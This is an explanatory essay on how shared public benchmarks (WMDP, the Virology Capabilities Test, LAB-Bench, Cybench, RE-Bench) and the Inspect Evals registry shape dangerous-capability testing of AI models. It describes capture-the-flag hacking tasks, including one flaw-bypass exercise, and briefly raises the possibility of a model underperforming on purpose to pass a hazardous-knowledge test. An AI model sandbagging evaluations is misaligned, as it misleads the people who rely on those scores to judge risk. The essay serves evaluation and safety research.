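# How Shared Public Benchmark Suites Shape Which AI Capabilities Get Tested

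## Shared tests as coordination without an agreement

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure what a model can do when someone tries to get harmful work out of it, rather than how well it behaves in ordinary use. No authority decides which abilities every tester must check or which tasks they must use, but many testers run the same few sets of tasks because anyone can download them. The people who wrote those tasks therefore have some influence over which dangers the whole field looks for.

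AI companies agree a fair amount on which broad subjects to test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and finds that three threats come up most often: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research, though only half of the policies list the last of these. Large-scale persuasion, self-replication and deception of the developer appear in fewer still. But each subject is much broader than a single test, so somebody still has to choose the tasks. "Cyberattack" covers everything from writing a convincing phishing email to staying hidden in a power company's network for months.

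### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A public suite is a benchmark whose tasks, or most of them, anyone can download and run. Examples are WMDP (questions on hazardous knowledge), Cybench (hacking exercises) and LAB-Bench (biology research tasks). Running a benchmark requires a harness, the software that feeds tasks to the model, carries out its actions and records the score. A model working as an agent also needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that let it take many steps in a row. Two organisations can run identical tasks and get different scores because their harnesses and scaffolds differ, or because one works harder at elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum,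 an association of AI developers, lists inconsistent implementation among the main weaknesses of benchmarks and notes that their tasks often connect only indirectly to real-world harm. The main advantage of benchmarks is speed, since a mostly automated assessment takes days.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and look for dangerous behaviour, changing their approach as they learn how the model responds. A virologist, for example, can follow up a half-right answer, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attempts and the model's access to tools can all change the results significantly. They add that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Red-teaming also tends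 to stop once the model produces harmful content. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

A human uplift study supplies that baseline. Researchers give one group of people access to the model, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do a harmful task or a safe stand-in for it. (Usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI, when it uses the word "uplift" at all, has applied it to changes between model versions and not to changes in what people can do.)

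The largest public trial in a biology laboratory shows how much work it takes to measure whether models help novices there. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group finished the core sequence of tasks. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success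 on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a mild hindrance and more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues had picked those models partly for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, so in this case models with high scores gave little measurable help. The result does not hold in every setting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on biology problems solved at a computer, and novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate both how much a model helps a person in a laboratory and how much a novice manages to get out of it.

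Uplift results also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. On the gene-assembly task, 60 people in the model group requested materials, but only 29 of them used both the right DNA fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. Poor manual technique and bad advice from the models each explain part of the failure. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, but measuring how that changes uplift would require another laboratory trial with novices, whereas rerunning a benchmark on a new model takes a few days. Outsiders can copy a red team's method or a trial's protocol, but they would still need the experts or the laboratory. They can copy a public suite in full, which makes it the natural thing for strangers to share.

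### Who tests, and where the results appear

Developers do much of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum says that at most leading developers, the team that assesses a model is separate from the team that builds it.

The best-known government testing institute is the UK AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. By October 2026, news reports were calling the US agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evidently the same body under a new name. Its independence is in some doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, and in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an account of officials asking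 staff to report informally to a White House office.

The third group consists of outside evaluators, meaning nonprofits, research institutes and companies that neither build nor regulate the leading models. They include METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risk. Some of these groups also write tests that others run. METR built RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and SecureBio helped build the Virology Capabilities Test. An outside evaluator can therefore shape a developer's testing without having access to the developer's model.

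Results appear mainly in system cards (also called model cards), the reports that developers publish with their models. Bengio and colleagues say that developers commonly include pre-release test results in these reports, along with basic facts about the model's training and limits. Government institutes and outside evaluators also publish their own reports or contribute passages to a developer's card.

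### Focal points and de facto standards

People can coordinate without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Grand Central stands out, and each person expects the other to notice that, so they can meet there even though many other places would serve as well. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. When people keep solving a recurring problem the same way, the solution becomes a convention, which each person follows because the others do.

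A standard can develop in the same way. The QWERTY keyboard layout became a de facto standard as typists learned it and manufacturers built for those typists. Other standards are set by a legislature or regulator, which can punish those who ignore them.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco, a government institute in London and a small nonprofit in Berlin each have two weeks to find out whether a new model is good at hacking. Without consulting one another, all three consider writing their own tasks, see that this would take the whole two weeks, and download Cybench, a free benchmark they have seen in other people's reports. All three therefore measure how well the model solves capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice system to recover a hidden string of text. None of them measures whether the model could stay unnoticed in a company's network for a month,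 though nobody decided to leave that out.

This is de facto coordination, or convergence on the same tests through separate choices rather than an agreement or a rule. The comparison with Schelling's travellers is only partly apt, because the travellers care only about matching each other. The three teams have some reason to match, since a score means more when others have published theirs, but each might well have taken the free suite even if nobody else used it. Two mechanisms are therefore at work, a wish for comparable results and a shared shortage of time, and they look the same from outside. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a team would do if the others switched to a different suite. A team that wanted comparable scores would follow them, while a team that wanted to save time would stay put unless the new suite were just as quick to use.

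Existing rules mostly leave the choice of tests open. METR's comparison quotes the relevant passages of two of them, and neither passage names a test. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories define measurable tiers of risk.

The United States government has come closer to a common test, but in private. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing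 AI models remains hidden* appeared, and the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Only the companies that have seen the framework could use it as a focal point, because others cannot coordinate around a test whose contents they don't know.

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training models on them. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a platform that grades models in select areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A private, held-out test like this can still produce comparable scores if a single body runs it on everyone's models, but other groups cannot download it and run it themselves.

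### What is tested, reported and decided

People who discuss "standard tests" often conflate which tests an organisation runs, which results it publishes, and what it does because of those results.

A system card shows which tests a developer reported, which may be fewer than it ran. A developer may run a dozen cyber tests and report four, perhaps because the others were unfinished or uninformative, or would have given attackers ideas. If four companies' cards all show the same suite, all four ran it, but they may also have run others. A capability missing from every card may still have been tested privately. Counts of overlap based on system cards therefore measure overlap in reporting, and they can overstate or understate overlap in testing.

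The link between a result and a decision is even looser. Most published safety policies contain if-then commitments, which require the developer to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a stated capability threshold. But the thresholds usually describe what people could do with a model, and it takes some argument to infer that from a benchmark score. One company's framework sets a threshold at "material uplift", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks it down for never specifying how much uplift is material.

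Developers also use the same kind of score for different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "relative capability assessment", in which a developer clears a new model because it scores below an older one already judged safe. In other cases, a high score only triggers slower and more expensive tests. Before any dangerous-capability testing begins, developers typically exempt a model from the full assessment if they expect it to stay well below the leading models on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their policies, while Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds. Two companies could therefore publish the same score on the same suite and make opposite decisions, each following its own policy.

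Sometimes the tests do not settle the matter. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that its publicly available model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the case and includes the company's warning that a clear answer might soon be "difficult or impossible" to obtain. A release decision then rests on judgement and safeguards as much as on any score. Shared suites may lead testers to converge on the first of the three steps but still differ widely on the third.

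### Less duplicated work, more shared blind spots

Writing a good test of a dangerous capability requires scarce experts, and checking that it measures what it should requires more. If every developer, institute and nonprofit did this alone, they would duplicate much of the work, and nobody could compare their results. Small organisations might not test at all. A shared public suite avoids these problems and lets outsiders rerun a developer's test to check the published number.

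The drawback of sharing tests is narrower coverage, the set of capabilities and risks that the tests in use can detect. Every suite has blind spots, and evaluators who all run the same suite share them. In the example of the three hacking tests, suppose that all three teams find nothing alarming. Their agreement shows that the score was not a fluke of one team's software, but none of the three results is evidence about whether the model could hide in a network, because the test they share does not measure that. Treating the results as three independent reassurances on that question would be a common-cause error, in which several evaluators go wrong together because they rely on the same flawed or incomplete test.

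Shared tests are most dangerous when their results are reassuring. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. If one team finds a dangerous ability, the finding stands no matter how many other teams missed it. But a finding of safety depends on how widely the testers looked, and ten organisations using the same suite may have looked no more widely than one. Separate tests would cover a wider range, but they would cost more and their results would be harder to compare. How much protection the field loses by sharing depends on how much the organisations' testing overlaps and how much private testing happens alongside the public suites.

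## What WMDP, Cybench, RE-Bench and the biology tests measure

Five public suites account for much of the shared testing. WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench are sets of questions with answer keys. Cybench gives a model a command line and a practice system to break into, and RE-Bench gives it a machine-learning problem and several hours to work on it. All five replace real attempts at harm with safer tasks that a computer can mark, so readers have to infer the dangerous capability from the score. That inference depends on details that a percentage in a system card leaves out, such as which questions the writers discarded and which people the model had to beat.

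### WMDP and the questions its writers removed

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and many universities built it at a cost of more than $200,000. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), developers' own tests for hazardous knowledge were private and covered only a few specific routes to harm, so outsiders could not use them to study or reduce the risk. The group wanted a public measure that would also give researchers a target for "unlearning", the attempt to delete chosen knowledge from a trained model. Papers such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still use it for unlearning.

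The WMDP questions are based on threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, the steps run from choosing an agent, through designing, building and testing it, to releasing it. In hacking, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after the break-in. Specialists wrote questions that a person working through those steps might need to answer, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

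The version of WMDP that Li and colleagues describe has 4,157 questions: 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry. The questions are spread unevenly over the threat models. In cybersecurity, 1,455 questions concern finding weaknesses and building tools to exploit them, which is often the hardest part of an attack, and 21 concern reconnaissance. About half of a model's cybersecurity score comes from exercises in reading assembly code, reading program functions and analysing network packets. In biology, Li and colleagues added nothing about releasing a pathogen beyond what the questions on historical weapons programmes already covered, because they judged the subject too sensitive.

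The number of questions also depends on the version. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions, as does the copy available through the *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of ready-to-run tests. Two published WMDP scores may therefore be based on somewhat different sets of questions.

A public test of weapons knowledge could teach people about weapons, so WMDP's questions cover material close to the dangerous knowledge rather than the dangerous knowledge itself. Some questions cover precursors, such as research on making known pathogens more transmissible, which comes before the creation of new ones. Others cover a single component, such as the part of a malicious program that triggers the attack. In chemistry, where one topic can contain both harmless and very harmful facts, the questions come from near the boundary between them.

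The team then immediately dropped every question that experts flagged as sensitive, based on their own judgment of the risks. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the set against United States export controls, which restrict the publication of some technical information.

The filter removes the knowledge that worries people most, so a WMDP score is informative only if models that know the surrounding material also tend to know what the filter removed. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive and kept private. They gave these questions to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after applying their unlearning method. In each case, accuracy on the private questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones.

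This supports the proxy, but the evidence is limited to two fairly small models from one period and one of the three subjects. The private questions were also multiple-choice, so the check shows that public questions can stand in for secret ones, which is a much weaker claim than that either can measure the ability to make a weapon. The correlation might also fail for a model whose developer removed the most hazardous papers from its training data. Such a model could still answer questions about neighbouring material correctly, and its WMDP score would then overstate its danger.

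In Li and colleagues' set-up, the harness takes whichever of the four answer letters the model rates most probable, then calculates the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6% in biology, 59.7% in chemistry and 51.8% in cybersecurity. The paper reports no human scores, so readers can't tell from it whether 81.6% is a typical score for a biology student or for a specialist.

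Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model could do well by reproducing a sentence from one of them. They add that the format cannot show whether a model would supply a fact unprompted when an attacker needed it. They conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high score does not show that a model can combine such knowledge into a working plan.

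A low score on WMDP is informative and a high one is ambiguous, which seems to contradict David Krueger's point that tests can show danger but not safety. Both can be true if knowledge is necessary for an attack but not sufficient. A low score is then reassuring about attacks that need this kind of knowledge, provided that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose and that WMDP is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. It has no bearing on dangers outside the test's three subjects. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety. They suggest that a high score could flag a model for slower and more thorough testing, such as red-teaming with biosecurity experts.

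### Laboratory troubleshooting and general biology

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help with laboratory problems, many of which aren't in any textbook. Researchers usually take such problems to a colleague, for example by showing a photograph of dying cells and describing what happened. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions using web search and discarded those they could answer. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image.

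The answer format matters a great deal when interpreting the scores. SecureBio recommends a "multiple-response" version, in which the model must select every correct statement in a list and none of the wrong ones (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). SecureBio's human experts averaged 22.1% on this version, even though they could search the internet and answered only questions from areas in which they had said they were strong.

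The format explains much of the specialists' low score in their own field. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. An expert can therefore give fairly good advice on individual statements and still fail nearly four questions in five.

OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published these results, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Frontier models have since passed the expert baselines, according to SecureBio's later results dashboard. But the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio thinks single experts often miss this consensus while models are surprisingly good at finding it. "Better than experts" here means agreeing with the consensus more often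 than one specialist does. SecureBio also noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. The key may be wrong in those cases, and a more accurate model would then score lower on them.

Like WMDP, the VCT leaves out some dangerous material, in this case a small portion of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. It also leaves out general methods of molecular and cell biology. SecureBio stresses that the test does not measure hazardousness as such, because virologists use every technique in it daily for good purposes. The assumption is that a model that can troubleshoot a routine experiment could also troubleshoot a dangerous one, which seems plausible to the extent that the methods are the same.

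The test has changed since its release, and some evaluators run only part of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, describes a set of 279 questions and leaves out the 172 that require images. The expert baseline on the remaining text-only questions is 21.1%. Most of the original questions included a picture because virologists often diagnose a problem by looking at it, so a text-only score measures a narrower skill than the test's name suggests.

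LAB-Bench has a different origin. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for biology, wrote its more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions to find out whether models could be useful research assistants. It was not trying to measure danger. Developers who test for biological risk have borrowed parts of it, mainly these four:

- ProtocolQA, on finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure
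- SeqQA, on working with DNA and protein sequences
- Cloning Scenarios, on planning how to assemble pieces of DNA
- FigQA, on reading figures from scientific papers

ProtocolQA shows how a test of general skill can become a weak test of risk. The model has to find errors that were inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They add that an actual attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a high score would mean for risk. The name "ProtocolQA" can also refer to different tests, since OpenAI has used its own open-ended version, in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one.

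The format has a large effect on scores. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, replaces many of the multiple-choice questions with open ones and makes models retrieve papers or work from files. Depending on the model, accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of the original. The newer tasks are harder in several ways, so removing the answer options does not explain the whole drop. Still, much of the models' success on LAB-Bench seems to have depended on being given the relevant material and a set of options that included the right answer.

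Ho and Berg found that the VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP were the public biology benchmarks developers reported most often in mid-2025. They consider the VCT by far the most informative of the three because its questions cover practical knowledge needed to work with animal viruses, while they compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. They still hesitate to conclude from any of the three that a model would help an amateur build a weapon. None of these benchmarks involves hands-on laboratory work. The weak results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial give some reason to share that hesitation, though the trial only tested models from mid-2025.

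### Cybench: finding the flag

Cybench has the model carry out capture-the-flag exercises, each set in a small system with at least one security flaw. The exercises come from competitions that people use to teach and test hackers. In 2024 the British government's testing institute and OpenAI were already evaluating models with exercises of this kind, but they kept theirs private, and the public collections came from contests for school or university students. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) created *Cybench* to give everyone a harder set.

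Cybench contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert. The tasks fall into six categories: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation of software flaws, and miscellaneous.

Zhang and colleagues chose these years partly because recent tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data. They also rated competitions on how many challenges still worked, how easy the challenges were to run and how good the published solutions were. This let them confirm that each of the 40 tasks can be solved, and an automatic check reruns a solution script for each. It also means that Cybench favours well-documented competitions, whose solutions were publicly available online before the benchmark existed.

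In a Cybench run, the model receives a short task description, some files and control of a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. In the original experiments, the model had 15 rounds. A run scores 1 if the model submits the correct flag and 0 otherwise.

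All-or-nothing marking shows little about a model that completes most of a task but not all of it, so Zhang and colleagues also split tasks into subtasks, each with its own question and answer. In the MOTP task, the model faces a login page that requires one-time passwords. The supplied code contains a username and password, and a second flaw lets a visitor bypass the one-time password. In the subtasks, the model must identify the file that contains the credentials, the file that contains the second flaw, the operator that causes that flaw, the type of value that exploits it and, finally, the flag.

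The same task can then yield three measures. Unguided performance is the score when the model has only the original description, without subtasks. Subtask-guided performance counts only the final question, after the model has gone through the earlier ones. Subtask performance is the share of all the questions that the model answered correctly. In one MOTP run, GPT-4o named the wrong file for the second flaw and got the other four questions right, so its subtask performance was 0.8 and its subtask-guided performance was 1.

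Of the three scores, the unguided score is the closest to what a model could do against a target on its own. The guided score is closer to what it could do with help from a knowledgeable person, because questions such as "which file contains the flaw?" reveal that there is a flaw in a file. Guidance did not always help in 2024. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o rose from 12.5% unguided to 17.5% guided, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%.

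Cybench uses first-solve time as its human comparison and has no human pass rate. First-solve time is how long the fastest team in the original competition took to solve the task. It ranges from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and the tasks are spread fairly evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. These observed times are a clear improvement on the difficulty points used in most earlier collections, which organisers assigned before anyone had played.

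First-solve time also predicted model performance well. Of the tasks with a first-solve time of 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and without guidance no model solved a task with a longer time. But an 11-minute first-solve time is the time taken by the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, and an ordinary professional working alone might need hours. The times are also hard to compare between contests, because other things being equal, the fastest of HackTheBox's 4,493 teams will be quicker than the fastest of Glacier's 831.

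Cybench has only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by solving seven tasks unguided (17.5%), and GPT-4o solved five. Small changes to the scaffold could shift a model's score by about as much as the gap between these two. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts per task, switching to a continuous terminal session raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o from 17.5% to 10%, partly because GPT-4o repeatedly omitted the newline character that submits a command. A gap of one or two tasks between two developers' models may therefore reflect the scaffolds more than the models.

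Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill in isolation, whereas real attacks can depend on chaining several discoveries together. They still argue that carefully chosen tasks are effective proxies for real hacking, and note that some of theirs use vulnerabilities from the public catalogue of known flaws in real software. Using real flaws makes the individual skills realistic, but it does not show how well a Cybench score predicts success against a live target. That would require a comparison with attacks on realistic networks.

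### RE-Bench: a day of research engineering

RE-Bench addresses the third of the common threats in company safety policies, AI that automates AI research. METR built it to compare AI agents with human experts on the kind of problems that research engineers at AI companies work on. It has only seven tasks, which METR calls environments, but each can occupy an expert for a full day. The table lists the tasks as METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) describes them, with the agent's starting result and the result of METR's solution. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

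| Environment | What the agent has to do | Starting result | METR's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust programming contest | Build prompts and tools that help GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the language Rust | 0% solved | 13% solved |
| Chatbot training | Turn the small model GPT-2 into a chatbot by reinforcement learning | 54% of comparisons won | 85% won |
| Scrambled embeddings | Repair a model whose internal table of word representations is out of order | Loss of 10.5 | Loss of 2.8 |
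| Fine-tuning script | Make a training script faster without changing what it does | 272 seconds | 94 seconds |
| GPU kernel | Speed up a running-total calculation on a graphics chip | 4.76 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| Scaling law | Predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones | Score of 0.24 | Score of 0.84 |
| Restricted architecture | Build a text model without using division or exponentiation | Loss of 7.64 | Loss of 4.6 |

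Seconds, losses and percentages cannot be averaged as they stand, so METR puts them on a common scale. If *s* is the agent's score, *s*₀ the starting score and *s*₁ the score of METR's solution, then

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

An agent that achieves nothing gets 0, one that matches METR's solution gets 1, and one that beats it gets more than 1.

METR scores the fine-tuning script by the natural logarithm of its running time. The starting script takes 272 seconds (ln 272 ≈ 5.61) and METR's solution takes 94 (ln 94 ≈ 4.54). If an agent cuts the time to 160 seconds (ln 160 ≈ 5.08), its normalised score is (5.08 − 5.61) / (4.54 − 5.61) = (−0.53) / (−1.07), or about 0.50. The minus signs cancel, so the formula works even though a lower time is better. The agent has achieved 63% of METR's reduction in seconds, but its score is lower than 0.63 because the logarithm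 measures proportional gains, so each further second saved counts for more than the last. An agent that got down to 80 seconds would score about 1.15.

The scale depends heavily on how good METR's own solution is. If METR's engineers had reached 60 seconds instead of 94, the same 160-second script would score 0.35. A half-point on one environment may therefore represent more or less skill than a half-point on another, and averaging over seven environments does not fix this. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a newer engineering benchmark, uses a similar formula but limits scores to between 0 and 1. According to its documentation, such scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly and "are not percentages of human capability", a caution that also applies to RE-Bench.

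To set the human baseline, METR recruited experts, gave them eight hours on an environment and told them to get the best score they could. They could use AI tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later METR paper that reuses these results, notes that this may have biased the human scores upwards. The baseline is therefore closer to the performance of an expert with the AI assistants of 2024 than to that of an expert alone, and would probably be higher if METR repeated the exercise with today's assistants.

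In the first results, from November 2024, AI agents did better than human experts when time was short, and the experts did better when it was long. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Agents could start producing and testing code at once, but gained less from extra time. According to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, from the podcast Cognitive Revolution, people "accomplish little in the first two hours" but are better at making progress hour after hour.

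METR's 32-hour human score is the best result from about four experts who each spent a day on the problem, with their time added together. An agent could likewise divide its time budget into many short attempts. This is a fair way to compare what humans and agents achieve in a given number of total hours, but it is weaker evidence of whether either could sustain a single project for a week.

Those results are now out of date. METR later converted the scores to pass or fail, setting the pass mark at the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. In METR's run logs, tabulated on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, GPT-4o passed none of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, passed about 97%. The pass rate measures how reliably a model matches the average expert, but not how far it exceeds that level.

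METR describes RE-Bench's seven environments as "example evaluation material". Each has a clear goal and a number to improve, and an agent can usually find out within minutes or hours whether a change has helped. Research at an AI company also involves deciding which questions deserve computing power, and sometimes waiting weeks for an experiment that turns out to be uninformative. An agent could be excellent at RE-Bench's tasks and mediocre at this other work. But speeding up the engineering alone might speed up AI research a good deal, so a high RE-Bench score could matter even if an agent never learned to choose its own questions.

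### From the score to the danger

All five suites thus leave readers to infer the dangers people fear from what the test records. That inference is most direct when the test closely resembles the harmful activity. Cybench and RE-Bench resemble it more closely than the question sets do, since the model has to produce something that works. But they also cover fewer situations. Cybench has 40 tasks and RE-Bench has seven, while WMDP has thousands of questions.

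The evidence for these steps is uneven. Li and colleagues checked one part of the WMDP step, from public questions to secret ones, and laboratory trials with novices provide evidence about the biology tests as a group. For Cybench and RE-Bench, the evidence is mainly that the tasks resemble real work. The table below lists the assumption a reader makes for each when treating a high score as a sign of danger.

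| Suite | What the test observes | Real-world capability it stands for | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | The model picks the right option out of four on topics close to hazardous ones | Supplying the knowledge for a biological, chemical or cyber attack | A model that knows the neighbouring material also knows what the filter removed, and can turn facts into a plan |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The model selects every correct statement about a virology experiment, often one that has gone wrong | Coaching someone through laboratory work on a dangerous virus | Advice on standard methods carries over to dangerous ones, and the person can describe the problem and carry out the advice by hand |
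| LAB-Bench | The model spots planted errors, works with sequences and reads figures | Speeding up biological research for someone who means harm | General research skill is what that person lacks, and the planted errors resemble real ones |
| Cybench | The model retrieves a hidden string from a small system that is sure to contain a flaw | Breaking into a real organisation's network | Skill at self-contained puzzles extends to choosing a target, chaining flaws together and evading defenders |
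| RE-Bench | The model improves a number on one of seven set problems within hours | Automating research at an AI company | Skill on short problems with quick feedback extends to long projects in which someone must first choose the question |

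## How Inspect Evals packages and distributes tests

A new benchmark usually comes as a paper and a folder of research code, and making that code work with a later model can be slow. An evaluation registry is a catalogue of benchmark implementations that are ready to run. Inspect Evals is the best-known registry in safety testing. In an autumn 2025 funding appeal, Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that then maintained it, called it the largest centralised repository of open-source evaluations. Arcadia Impact also listed the British and American government institutes, METR and the think tank RAND among the registry's users.

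Inspect Evals is a collection of tests that run on Inspect, a separate harness written by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### From a paper to a single command

UK AISI's *Inspect*, which introduces the harness, divides every test into three main parts. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). The solver turns the input into an answer. The simplest solver calls the model once, while others run an agent for many turns. The scorer compares the answer with the target. If the model has to run commands, the test also needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep those commands from affecting anything outside it.

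Example code in UK AISI's *Tutorial* shows how these parts fit together in a capture-the-flag exercise. Each sample contains a description of the challenge and the files to copy into the sandbox. The solver is a ready-made agent that can run commands and Python code. It stops the run after 30 messages and allows three attempts at the answer. The scorer passes the run if the submitted answer contains the flag. Because the parts are separate, a team can replace the agent with a better one without changing the tasks or the scoring.

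Cybench is in the registry, with its tasks rewritten as Inspect samples. A user can install the package and run `inspect eval inspect_evals/cybench --model` followed by a model name. Inspect sets up the sandbox for each task, runs the agent, and reports the share of tasks solved. To test a newer model, the user changes the model name.

Running a benchmark can take more than a single command. According to the registry's instructions for the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the Docker sandbox gives the model unrestricted access to the network, so the user must first set a variable to acknowledge the risk. The Kubernetes sandbox can limit which sites the model reaches but requires an additional installation.

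Each run also produces a log, which the user can open in a browser to read what the model did on every sample. The log helps explain a score of zero, which can mean that the model lacked the skill, refused the task, or was given a broken tool in the sandbox. A second model can scan the log for refusals and broken environments.

The packaged version of Cybench has 39 of the 40 published tasks. In March 2026 the maintainers removed MOTP, the exercise with one-time passwords, over a concern about its software licence. Losing one task hardly changes a score, but the removal altered the test for everyone who installs the current version, for a reason unrelated to hacking ability.

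### Why a listing affects what people test

Without a shared package, each organisation repeats the same preparation. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, which announced a toolkit for hacking tests, describes teams rewriting sandboxes, model connections and run scripts for every new benchmark. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI systems, gave up its own harness after a three-month trial of Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo cited Inspect features that would have taken it months to build.

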